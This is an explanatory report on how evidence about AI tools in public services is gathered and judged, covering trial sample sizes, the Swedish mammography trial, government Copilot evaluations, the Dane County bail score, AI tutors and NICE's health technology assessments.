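A trial that is too small can miss a real benefit, as may have happened with Wisconsin's dropout scores. If p₁ is the rate of wrong decisions without the tool and p₂ the rate with it, the standard formula for the number of cases in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% when the tool makes no difference. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For a fall in wrong decisions from 10% to 8%,

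n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0736) / 0.0004 ≈ 3,200.

The agency therefore needs about 6,400 cases in total and has to establish the right answer in each. Smaller effects take many more cases to detect, because the number needed rises roughly with the inverse square of the difference. Detecting a fall from 10% to 9% takes about 13,500 cases in each group. The encouragement design above shrinks a two-point effect to 0.8 points, so it needs roughly six times as many cases as a trial that controls access.

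The formula also assumes that cases are independent. If the agency randomises officials and each handles 100 cases, a strict official's decisions will resemble one another and so provide less information than the same number of independent decisions. The required number of cases grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per official and ρ measures how alike one official's cases are. Even a ρ of 0.02 triples the number, to about 9,500 cases in each group.

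Rare harms are even harder to rule out. If a harm occurs at rate r, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives r ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. A pilot of 300 cases with no serious harm is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 1%. At an agency that handles 100,000 claims a year, a 1% rate would mean 1,000 serious harms. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a serious harm.

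### The Swedish mammography trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) is a good model of outcome evidence. In Sweden, as in much of Europe, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram, and radiologists are in short supply. Researchers at Lund University tested whether software could eliminate most second readings without causing more cancers to be missed.

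*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites in southwest Sweden, and 172 declined to take part. Once a woman's images were ready, the hospital computer randomly assigned her to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read the images without AI. In the other group, a commercial system called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 for risk. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the group. For scores of 8 or more, the radiologists could also display marks around suspicious areas after looking at the images themselves. The radiologists always made the final decision, and they recalled only 39% of the women whose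 examinations were among the roughly 1% that the software rated highest risk.

The researchers chose the rate of *interval cancers* as their main outcome in advance. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. Interval cancers tend to be aggressive, and their rate is a better test of whether a tool helps than the number of cancers found at screening, which a tool can raise by detecting growths that would never have caused trouble.

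After 80,033 women had joined the trial, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) checked whether it was safe to continue and published the first report, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The AI group had to have more than 3 detected cancers per 1,000 women, and it had 6.1. This limit was lenient, because the control group had 5.1 and the AI group could have had two-fifths fewer than that and still passed. Hernström and colleagues later reported detection and workload for the whole trial. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the main outcome in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

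| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The number of readings fell by 44%, and the number of cancers found at screening rose by 29%, with almost no change in false alarms. Both results are strong. The workload figure counts readings rather than hours, but it is very unlikely that the remaining readings slowed enough to cancel out a saving of that size.

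The trial did not establish that AI reduced interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", and the interval cancer rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. This was a *non-inferiority* trial, which tests whether a new method is no worse than the old one by more than a set margin, in this case 20%. The upper limit of 18% is just inside that margin, so the trial showed that halving the readings did not cause a large rise in missed cancers. By the formula above, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group to show that a fall from 1.76 to 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women was real.

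The trial also doesn't show how much the extra detection helped. Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI, yet only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Because women were assigned at random, the two groups should have started with about the same number of tumours, so most of the other 65 were probably still undiscovered in the control group. Some of the extra cancers would have turned up at a later screening, and finding them early may have spared women harsher treatment. Others might never have caused symptoms, in which case the women had treatment they did not need. The types of cancer found are mixed evidence of benefit. AI-supported reading found 16 invasive cancers of the dangerous triple-negative type where standard reading found 6, and it did not find more of the mildest non-invasive growths. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade. As Sánchez points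 out, none of the three reports measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

The trial tested a whole way of working, so it cannot separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks on the images. The researchers used one AI product, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists, and they did not record ethnicity. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez says that cost-effectiveness is still unknown. The software has also changed since the version used in the trial.

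Many Swedish regions have already started to use AI-supported screening, according to Lund University. England is running its own trial first. The NHS has begun recruiting and will invite nearly 700,000 women, The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports. The programme will cost £10 million over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). There is a reasonable case for repeating the work, because the NHS screens women every three years, rather than every two years or more often, so a missed cancer has longer to grow. The silent trial in London also showed how badly a threshold can perform in a new setting. The longer gap between screenings produces more interval cancers to count, about 2.9 per 1,000 women in the NHS data that Kelly and colleagues used. At that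 rate, splitting 700,000 women evenly into two groups would give about an 80% chance of detecting a 12% fall in interval cancers.

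## What have trials of AI in public services found?

Outside medicine, public authorities have mostly tested AI by giving it to staff and asking them how it went. The few randomised trials, mainly in courts and schools, have had more mixed results than these surveys.

### Copilot in British government offices

From October to December 2024, the British government gave 20,000 officials in 12 organisations Microsoft 365 Copilot, a language model built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. Copilot drafts text, summarises meetings and answers questions about a user's files. Users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025).

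That figure comes from one survey question, which 7,115 users answered by choosing a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" up to "more than an hour". Analysts replaced each range with its midpoint and counted the top one as 60 minutes. There was no comparison group. About 36% of the 20,000 licence holders replied, so if the others saved nothing, the average across all of them would be about nine minutes.

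The government mentioned few of these doubts when it presented the result. A written statement to the UK Parliament (2025) called the methodology robust. The UK government's *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks* mentioned work coaches speeding up support for job seekers, although the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) gave no Copilot licences to Jobcentre staff during its trial. The Government Digital Service was more careful, and acknowledged that it could not tell how people had spent the time they saved.

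The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organisations, looked more closely at its own 1,000 licences. About 70% of them went to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. The department asked licence holders to keep a diary for one week, and 300 supplied usable ones. For each task, they recorded how long it took with Copilot and estimated how long it would have taken without. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) first calculates

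saving = estimated time without Copilot − time with Copilot.

The evaluators counted all the time spent on a task as a loss if the user discarded the output or did the task only because Copilot was there. With this correction, image generation went from an average saving of 1.5 hours per task to a loss of 0.5 hours. The saving on data analysis fell from 2 hours to 0.6. Drafting documents had the largest corrected saving, 1.3 hours, down from 1.5.

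Multiplying the corrected averages by the number of tasks gives about two hours saved a week for each person who kept a diary, or roughly 25 minutes a day. The two evaluations therefore found similar time savings, but they differ on the value of that time, because the Department for Business and Trade looked for higher productivity and found no robust evidence of it. The evaluators consulted six colleagues without Copilot, who had noticed no improvement in the people who had it. However, the department acknowledged that productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation and that it had collected little data on it, so the evaluation may have missed an increase.

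The evaluators also watched 11 people do short tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst then marked the work from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used the tool.

| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
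| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Eleven people are far too few to support firm conclusions, and one unusually quick worker could change the result in a row of the table. Still, people who kept diaries had reported that Copilot saved them over half an hour on each data analysis, while the people observed were slower with it and made more mistakes.

The newest British evaluation is the first of the three with a proper comparison group. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compares survey answers from 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users, adjusting for job, grade and enthusiasm for AI, and estimates that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. This is better evidence than the earlier estimate of 26 minutes, but it still relies on self-reports. Licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, and nobody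 took measurements before the trial began. In April 2025, nine months before publishing the evaluation, the department gave all its staff a free version of Copilot. The trial did not test that version, which has no access to departmental files.

In a separate British trial of AI coding assistants, users again estimated their own time savings and reported even more, 56 minutes a day. According to Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*, the trial's report warned that respondents may have been too optimistic or counted some savings twice, and said that the trial would not influence procurement.

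### Australia and Ireland

The Australian government trialled Microsoft 365 Copilot with volunteers in 2024, using about 5,765 licences across 56 agencies. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024) reports that participants estimated it saved them around an hour a day on summaries, first drafts and searches for information, but only a third used it daily. Up to 7% said it added time to some activities.

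The Australian Treasury evaluated its part of the trial separately. Over 14 weeks, 218 staff had access to Copilot, and most used it two or three times a week or less. Some had expected far more of it and stopped using it. The Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) found improvements in basic administrative work but no clear evidence of better work outcomes. The evaluators recommended introducing any future product gradually and suggested an experiment once the technology had matured.

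The Australian government has since decided to build its own assistant, GovAI Chat, and in *Tools*, the Digital Transformation Agency promises it to everyone in the public service. The Australian Department of Finance (2026) lists A$166.4 million over three years to expand the underlying platform and to design, build and pilot the assistant. GovAI scheduled a first trial for April 2026 and a second for July. The staged timetable follows the Treasury's advice, but the agency promised universal access before there were any results.

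Randomised evidence on office work in government is scarce. Leigh and Wong (2024) registered an experiment, *Investigating the productivity impact of Generative AI in the public sector*, in which Australian public servants would do two tasks with AI and two without, and senior officials would mark the answers. They planned for only 10 to 20 participants and had posted no results on the trial registry by February 2026. The Central Bank of Ireland ran a larger randomised trial, in which 143 staff did a document comprehension task and a data analysis task. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) concludes that generative AI can raise performance significantly, depending on the task. The tasks resembled the bank's real work, but the timed exercises did not cover most of what happens to a document afterwards.

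All these trials used older software that is much less capable than today's models. Repeating the Excel test, for instance, might well give a different result.

### Why saved minutes may not show up as output

Twenty-six minutes is about 6% of a seven-and-a-half-hour working day. If officials put all of that time back into the same work, an office that closes 1,000 cases a week would close about 1,060. A department could check this, along with the number of cases that come back because of mistakes, from records it already keeps, but none of the three British Copilot evaluations did so.

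The estimates of time saved are probably too high, which is one reason to expect a smaller gain. Users have to guess how long a task would have taken without the tool, and most of them are volunteers who like it. They also report on tasks they chose to give it. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites a trial of Copilot with more than 6,000 users in 60 organisations, in which users completed documents 12% faster. At that rate, British diarists would save the 1.3 hours they reported per drafting task only if the document normally took nearly 11 hours. Some may have been writing documents that took that long, but probably not most.

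Time saved on one task can be lost at a later stage. A briefing that takes one hour to draft instead of two reaches the minister no sooner if it then waits three days for clearance. The Australian Treasury similarly thought that its own results might be hard to trace because most work goes through further revisions before it is final. Some work also shifts to other people. If an official makes a set of slides eight minutes faster but with errors, the time someone spends correcting them reduces or cancels the saving.

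People may spend the time they save on something else. Users in the Department for Business and Trade mentioned strategic work, training and lunchtime walks. Walks may benefit officials, but they do not reduce waiting times for the public.

The best argument for buying the licences anyway is that they are cheap. The Australian Treasury calculated that a mid-level official would cover the cost by moving 13 minutes a week from low-value to high-value work. The British estimate of 26 minutes a day comes to 130 minutes a week, so a licence at the Australian price would still cover its cost if that estimate were ten times too high. The calculation leaves out training, errors and time spent checking the output, and it depends on the official using the 13 minutes productively. But it suggests that an office assistant is much easier to justify than a tool that decides who gets investigated or jailed.

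Comparing AI office assistants with no AI use is also becoming harder, because staff in the group without official licences may be using other AI tools. In a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public sector workers in Britain, the United States, South Africa and the European Union, 68% had already used generative AI at work, according to *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026).

### A risk score in the courts of Dane County

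Dane County, Wisconsin, ran one of the most careful trials of an algorithm in any public service, testing whether a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment would improve bail decisions. Soon after an arrest, a judicial officer called a commissioner decides whether the person can go free on a signature (a signature bond) or must first deposit money (cash bail). The score uses age and criminal history to rate the person's risk of missing court and of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violence. A fixed formula turns the ratings into a recommendation, which the commissioner can ignore.

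From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, commissioners saw the score in a randomly chosen half of cases. Researchers then followed the defendants for two years.

Judging whether the decisions were right is difficult, because nobody knows what a person who had to post cash bail would have done if released on a signature. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a paper from a team that includes the statistician Kosuke Imai, found a way around this. Randomisation makes the two groups alike, so the share of people who would behave well if released is the same in both. Suppose that share is 70%. If commissioners release 55% of all defendants who then behave well, they must have imposed cash bail needlessly on the other 15%. The researchers do not know the 70%, but it cancels out when they compare the groups:

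change in error rate = change in wrong releases − change in right releases.

Both terms on the right are observable. If the score leads commissioners to release 2% fewer people who would have behaved well, needless cash bail has risen by exactly 2% of cases. This assumes that the score affects defendants only through the commissioner's decision, and that commissioners do not apply what they learned from the score to cases where they could not see it.

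The score did not improve the accuracy of the decisions. Commissioners agreed with its recommendation in about 70% of cases when they could not see it and in about 75% when they could. In the 1,891 cases covered by the 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues, commissioners imposed cash bail 25.2% of the time without the score and 25.6% with it. If they had always followed the recommendation, the figure would have been about 36%. The researchers found that relying on the score alone would have led to worse decisions than the commissioners made, mainly because more people who did not need cash bail would have had it imposed on them. The large language model they tried also did worse than the commissioners.

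An earlier analysis by Imai and colleagues, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found hints that the score made commissioners more lenient towards women and stricter with men it rated as risky. The analysis found no substantial effect on racial differences.

The final results, published in January 2024 as *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues), confirmed that the score had changed decisions modestly. For example, among people with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when commissioners could see the score and 58% when they could not. But 28% of defendants in the group with visible scores committed new crimes, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not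 differ significantly either.

Griffin and colleagues conclude that the score "simply had no effect", which is slightly too strong because a small benefit or harm could have gone unnoticed. With groups the size of those in the interim data, the margin of error on the difference in new crime would be about four percentage points either way.

They offer two likely explanations. The score did not separate risky people from safe ones very well in Dane County. Bail itself also seemed to matter little, because they estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would behave differently depending on the commissioner's decision. If that is right, even a perfect score could have changed the behaviour of at most about one defendant in 20. Wisconsin's schools may have had a similar problem with their dropout scores, because identifying the pupils at risk was probably not the main difficulty. Dane County's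 result fits the conclusion of *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

Dane County ran a randomised trial of the score but did not make the score's future depend on the result. A memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that commissioners would get the score for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020, four years before the trial's final report. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* reported the disappointing result frankly, but still described the score as a tool in use. In November 2026, the council's *Pretrial Subcommittee Initiatives* still linked the score, "in combination with other pretrial improvements", to higher rates of release. In February 2026, Dane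 County (2026) announced a 12-month review of its pretrial system, with help from an organisation that the score's original funder supports.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam used a pilot to decide whether to adopt Smart Check, a model the city built to pick out welfare applications that needed closer investigation. The city took unusual care over the model. Developers left nationality, sex and age out of the inputs, and the city consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients, which objected to the project. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reconstructed what happened in a joint investigation in 2025.

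In early tests, the model wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others. The developers reduced the gap by giving some past cases more weight in training. When they tried the model on live applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, and the city abandoned it.

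Reweighting of this kind balances errors among past applicants, but the balance may not hold when new applicants differ from them. Chance may also have played a part, since a short pilot can't measure gaps between groups precisely. For example, if a model wrongly flagged 30% of 200 correct applications from one group and 36% of 200 from another, the margin of error on that six-point gap would be about nine points either way. The true gap could be larger or run in the opposite direction. The failure to beat caseworkers was therefore probably the better reason to stop. Even a perfectly fair model would have had no benefit to justify its cost if it found no more errors than the existing staff.

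### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomised trials of AI tutors, all published in 2026, had very different results. In Sierra Leone, teachers led eight weeks of classes with Google's Gemini tutor. Google DeepMind reported in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* that maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations. That gain would move a typical pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, and is more than pupils there usually make in a year. The company was testing its own product, which is a reason to want an independent repeat of the trial.

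Oreopoulos and Low studied 18 Tennessee middle schools that used Khan Academy's online lessons in *One Click Away*. Pupils with an AI tutor made small gains, but so did pupils who had the lessons without one, and few pupils used the tutor much. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same course at a US university and found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a typical student down to about the 36th percentile.

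A school board that read only one of these trials could conclude that AI tutors are excellent, pointless or harmful, depending on the trial. The trials do not contradict one another, because they differ in the product, the age of the students, the role of the teacher and the measure of success, but they cannot show which of those differences affected the results.

### Carrying results from one place to another

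Some differences between places are easy to allow for. If a tutor helps only the pupils who use it, then

average effect = share of pupils who use it × average effect on those who do.

If a tutor raises its users' scores by 0.4 standard deviations, the average across all pupils rises by 0.24 where 60% of them use it and by 0.04 where 10% do. Low use could therefore explain much of the gap between the results in Tennessee and Sierra Leone. A school can measure use within weeks.

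The average gain also depends on the mix of people. In Sierra Leone, stronger pupils gained most. If, for illustration, the stronger half gained 0.40 and the weaker half 0.12, the average would be 0.26, but a district where only a fifth of pupils resemble the stronger half should expect about 0.18.

But no adjustment of this kind can explain the university result, because an average of positive effects is always positive. The tutor's effect must have been different there. Perhaps students let it do work they would otherwise have learned from, while teachers in Sierra Leone prevented this. This is a guess, and testing it would take a trial that varies the teacher's role but keeps the product the same.

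The same problem arises with the bail score. Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, adopted it in 2014 along with training and other policy changes. A study of more than 60,000 cases there found more releases and no rise in new crime or missed court dates, according to *Pretrial reform in Mecklenburg County leads to increased pretrial release*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which funded the score. Dane County used the same score and saw no such increase in releases. The other changes may have caused the increase in Mecklenburg. There may also have been less room for an increase in Dane County, where commissioners already gave signature bonds to about three-quarters of defendants without seeing the score.

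An agency that wants to rely on another authority's trial should check what the comparison group had and what staff did with the output before looking at the size of the effect. If its own practice differs at one step, it can often test that step cheaply. For example, a court could use old cases to check whether the score separates risky defendants from safe ones locally. The score's failure to do this seems to have been one of two problems in Dane County. It is much harder to find out whether bail changes anyone's behaviour, and a better algorithm would not help the court do so.

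## How do health technology assessment bodies decide whether to adopt a technology?

A medical device usually has to pass two reviews before a public health service pays for it. First, a regulator decides whether a company may sell the device, judging mainly whether it is safe and performs as its maker claims. Then a payer, or a body advising the payer, decides whether the device is worth buying. Health technology assessment (HTA) bodies work at this second stage, asking whether patients do better with the device than with existing care and whether the improvement justifies the price.

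### Permission to sell

Most AI medical devices reach the US market through the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports that 668 of the 691 AI devices cleared by 2023 took this route. The older product may have been cleared the same way, so a series of devices can reach the market without anyone running a trial.

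Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials. In three of those trials, the main measure was an outcome patients would care about, such as death, serious illness or the ability to live independently. Most of the others measured accuracy or something similar.

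These figures are probably too low. The researchers found the trials through links on the FDA's summary pages, and companies sponsored 32 of the 34, so the search could easily have missed university-run trials like Lund University's on mammography. But other counts are also low. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found six randomised trials among its 691 devices. A review of 903 devices, cited in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, found that 24% had no clinical performance study at all and that only 2% of the studies were randomised trials.

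This does not show that the FDA is failing at its task, because software that measures the width of an artery can be safe to sell without a trial of its effect on deaths. The problem comes when buyers treat permission to sell as proof of benefit. According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, American reimbursement policies cover cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown that they improve outcomes, so payers add little scrutiny beyond the FDA's.

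### From scope to recommendation

In England, NICE advises the payer and assesses a device only for the purpose the regulator has approved. NICE's manual for health technology describes how evaluations are done.

NICE starts with a *scope*, which defines the use of the product, the patients, the outcomes and any changes that hospitals would have to make for the product to work. NICE picks outcomes that are relevant to the decision, even if no company has measured them. The scope also names the comparator, which is established NHS practice, or doing nothing if the NHS has no current practice. The comparator normally excludes the new technology, even if some hospitals already use it, because otherwise NICE would be comparing the product with itself.

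An external assessment group then searches for studies and judges their quality, as well as the quality of any unpublished data that companies supply at NICE's request. Results for one product do not normally count as evidence for another. This matters for AI because two products that do the same job may have been trained on very different data.

The group usually builds an economic model that estimates costs and health with and without the product, often over a patient's lifetime. Few trials of diagnostic tests follow patients long enough to measure the final outcome, so the modellers use *linked evidence*. They take the test's effect on diagnosis from one study and the treatment's effect on health from another, and they have to justify each link.

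A committee considers the model alongside testimony from clinicians and patients. It can ask for stronger evidence where the NHS would spend a lot or patients would face more risk. It can then recommend routine use, use while companies collect more evidence, use only in research, or no use. If the committee restricts a product to research, hospitals cannot pay for it from core NHS funds.

### Putting a price on health

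NICE compares very different treatments by measuring their effects in *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs), which combine length and quality of life. One QALY is a year in full health, or two years at half of full quality. A product's *net monetary benefit* per patient is

threshold × QALYs gained − added cost,

where the threshold is the most that the health service will normally pay for one QALY.

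Suppose an AI tool adds £40 to the cost of each patient's care and 0.003 QALYs to their health, which is about one extra day in full health. At £25,000 per QALY, the health gain is worth £75 and the net benefit is £35. If the gain is 0.001 QALYs, it is worth £25, which is £15 less than the NHS spends to get it. The tool breaks even at 0.0016 QALYs, or 14 hours in full health.

An average this small can include large effects on a few patients. A gain of 0.003 QALYs per patient could mean that one patient in 1,000 gains three years in full health and the other 999 gain nothing. A trial would need a huge number of patients to detect that reliably. That is a good reason to use a model, but the model's result is only as reliable as its least reliable part.

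Which threshold applies depends on how NICE evaluates the product. In 2026, the range for technology appraisals rose from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY. As of June, the older range still applied to NICE's other guidance on health technology. A tool that costs £40 per patient and adds 0.0018 QALYs would have a net benefit of −£4 at £20,000 per QALY and £5 at £25,000, so the same product could fail by one route and pass by the other. The threshold is partly a political choice, because the government decided to raise it and, according to NICE, did so partly to support the life sciences industry.

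The higher range applies to the AI tools for prostate cancer that are now in the national funding scheme, because they are going through a technology appraisal. NICE scheduled the committee meeting for 18 November 2026 and plans to publish its guidance in April 2027.

### Software that reads brain scans

NICE's evaluation of AI for stroke shows how this works when the evidence is poor. Most strokes happen because a clot cuts off blood to part of the brain. Doctors can dissolve the clot with a drug or, if it blocks a large artery, remove it in an operation called a thrombectomy. Delay worsens the damage, and many hospitals have to transfer patients elsewhere for a thrombectomy. Several companies sell software that looks for blockages on CT scans and lets specialists at another hospital see the images quickly.

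*Software with artificial intelligence-derived algorithms for analysing CT brain scans* (Westwood, Ramaekers and colleagues, 2024) assessed products from 13 companies for NICE. It found no eligible studies for nine of the companies. In single studies of the other four companies' software, sensitivity for large blockages ranged from 84% to 98% and specificity from 79% to 98%.

These favourable figures described the software working alone, but hospitals use it to help clinicians. No eligible study had measured how many blockages clinicians found with and without it. Software that finds 95% of blockages does not help clinicians find more if it misses the same ones they do. Most of the studies that compared treatment before and after hospitals installed the software found that patients were treated faster afterwards. But those studies covered only treated patients, so they could not show whether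 the software had led clinicians to overlook anyone.

Westwood and colleagues filled the gap by asking clinical experts to estimate how accurate clinicians would be with and without an average AI product. The experts saw the published results first. They did not give separate estimates for each product, because the researchers thought that would be too difficult.

The estimates went into a model that links accuracy to health. In simplified form,

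The quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) gained per patient are the product of four numbers: the share of patients with a large blockage, the share of those patients who are suitable for thrombectomy, the increase in the share detected, and the QALYs gained per thrombectomy.

With invented figures of 20%, 50%, two percentage points and 1.5 QALYs, the gain is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 1.5 = 0.003 QALYs per patient, the same as in the £40 example. If the software raises detection by only two-thirds of a percentage point, the gain falls to 0.001 QALYs and the tool is no longer worth £40. The decision can therefore depend on whether doctors spot one or two more blockages in every hundred.

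The real model grouped patients by their level of disability 90 days after the stroke, which depended on whether they had received a thrombectomy. It then followed each group year by year for the rest of their lives, assigning a cost and a quality of life to each level of disability. A missed blockage led to worse health, while a false alarm only added costs, such as a needless transfer, because experts expected doctors to notice the mistake before operating.

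On average, the software added 0.003 QALYs and £8.61 per patient. These averages make it cost-effective at any threshold above £3,380 per QALY and imply a net benefit of about £42 per patient at £20,000. But the probability that it was cost-effective at £20,000 was only 54%, because the average gain was small compared with the uncertainty about how much the software helped clinicians. Westwood and colleagues concluded that their economic analysis gave no grounds to prefer the software over current practice.

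The researchers had agreed their protocol in July 2021. By the committee's third meeting, in August 2023, 99 of England's 107 stroke units already had AI software, according to NICE's *Committee discussion*. New studies suggested that the software might lead to more thrombectomies, and in the model even a small increase would justify the cost. The committee declined to recommend routine use but thought it would be wrong to tell hospitals to stop using the software.

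NICE's *Recommendations* now allow three products (e-Stroke, RapidAI and Viz) to be used while more evidence is collected, and restrict ten to research. NICE's decisions can also depend on regulatory approval. NICE (2024) allowed Viz only once it had a high enough class of CE mark, the European regulatory mark.

The delay also made better evidence harder to get. The assessment group told the committee that the software's widespread use limited the scope for some high-quality studies, since few hospitals without it remained for comparison. The group suggested reanalysing old radiology reports instead.

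NICE's comparator may also have been too weak. Several experts told the committee that much of the benefit could come from sending scans quickly between hospitals, which does not require AI. A better test would have compared the AI with fast image sharing alone. Stakeholders doubted that existing NHS systems could provide this without substantial spending, but a model could have included that spending.

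The NHS extended the software to all stroke centres in summer 2024, more than a year before the main English study appeared. NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) reports that thrombectomy rates rose from 2.3% to 4.6% of patients at 26 hospitals in the study, and from 1.6% to 2.6% at the other 81. The rise was 1.3 percentage points larger at the 26 hospitals. That difference could understate the software's effect, because many of the other hospitals were installing AI too, or overstate it, because nobody assigned the software to hospitals at random.

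A separate test in 2025 addressed the gap that NICE had identified. In *Artificial intelligence assisted detection of large vessel occlusion on CT angiography*, 21 NHS clinicians each read the same 20 scans twice, more than two weeks apart, once with e-Stroke's software for finding blockages and once without it. They detected blockages more accurately and worked faster with the software. But only ten of the scans showed a blockage, far too few to represent the variety of real cases.

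The software is probably worth its price, because it is cheap and, in NICE's model, very little extra treatment is enough to justify it. It is much less clear how much of the benefit comes from the AI.

### Evidence standards for everything else

Most digital products never get a full evaluation. Harmala and colleagues count 236 digital technologies in 33 NICE evaluations since 2010, and 28 of those evaluations used NICE's process for early-stage products. Hospitals that have to choose a product NICE has not evaluated can use its *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies*, which dates from 2019 and has covered AI since 2022.

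The framework sorts products into three tiers. Tier A is for software that helps run a service, such as a tool for scheduling staff. Tier B covers software that gives people health information or helps them record and manage their own health. Tier C covers software that diagnoses, treats or guides care.

NICE's *Evidence standards tables* list 21 standards on design, claimed value, performance, value for money and deployment. Seventeen apply to tier A, 20 to tier B and all 21 to tier C. Only tier C products need evidence that they are effective enough to support their claimed benefits (standard 14). Products in every tier should have real-world evidence that the claimed benefits can be achieved in practice (standard 15). If buying a product carries a higher financial risk, the company should also provide a cost-effectiveness analysis, whatever the tier (standard 18).

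Requiring less evidence for staff rota software than for a cancer detector is sensible, but a product's function is an imperfect guide to the harm it can do. A scheduling tool that pushes the wrong patients to the back of a queue could cause more harm than a diagnostic tool whose results a doctor checks. Standard 15 offers some protection against this if buyers take it seriously.

The framework also does not determine which products are adopted. Companies and buyers apply it themselves, and a hospital can buy a product that fails standard 14. NICE warns that meeting the standards does not mean a product has its endorsement or a regulator's approval.

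### France and the European Union

France's HTA body, the Haute Autorité de Santé (HAS), separates clinical benefit from cost more than NICE does. For devices that individual patients use, a HAS committee first judges whether the clinical benefit is sufficient for public health insurance to cover the product. It then rates the improvement over the comparator on a five-level scale, from major to none. A different public body negotiates the price, and a better rating strengthens the company's position. HAS also examines the cost-effectiveness of some products for which companies claim a substantial improvement, but France has no official cost-per-QALY threshold.

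The two methods can lead to different decisions about the same product. The stroke software's expected gain was tiny, but NICE could still find it worthwhile because it cost so little. A French committee that saw only a tiny gain would give it a low rating, which would mainly limit its price. Much of the software that French hospitals buy for their own staff, including many tools for reading scans, never goes through this process because hospitals pay for it from their own budgets.

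Under European Union rules that have applied since January 2025, member states carry out *joint clinical assessments*, which review the clinical evidence on a product once for the whole EU. The assessment of a medical device starts as soon as the device has its regulatory certificate, according to rules published on EUR-Lex. Joint assessments could spare companies from submitting the same evidence 27 times, but decisions won't be uniform because each country still decides whether to pay. Gillard, Dimitrova and Ioannou note in *Preparing for EU-Level HTA of Medical Devices* that national systems for paying for devices remain very different.

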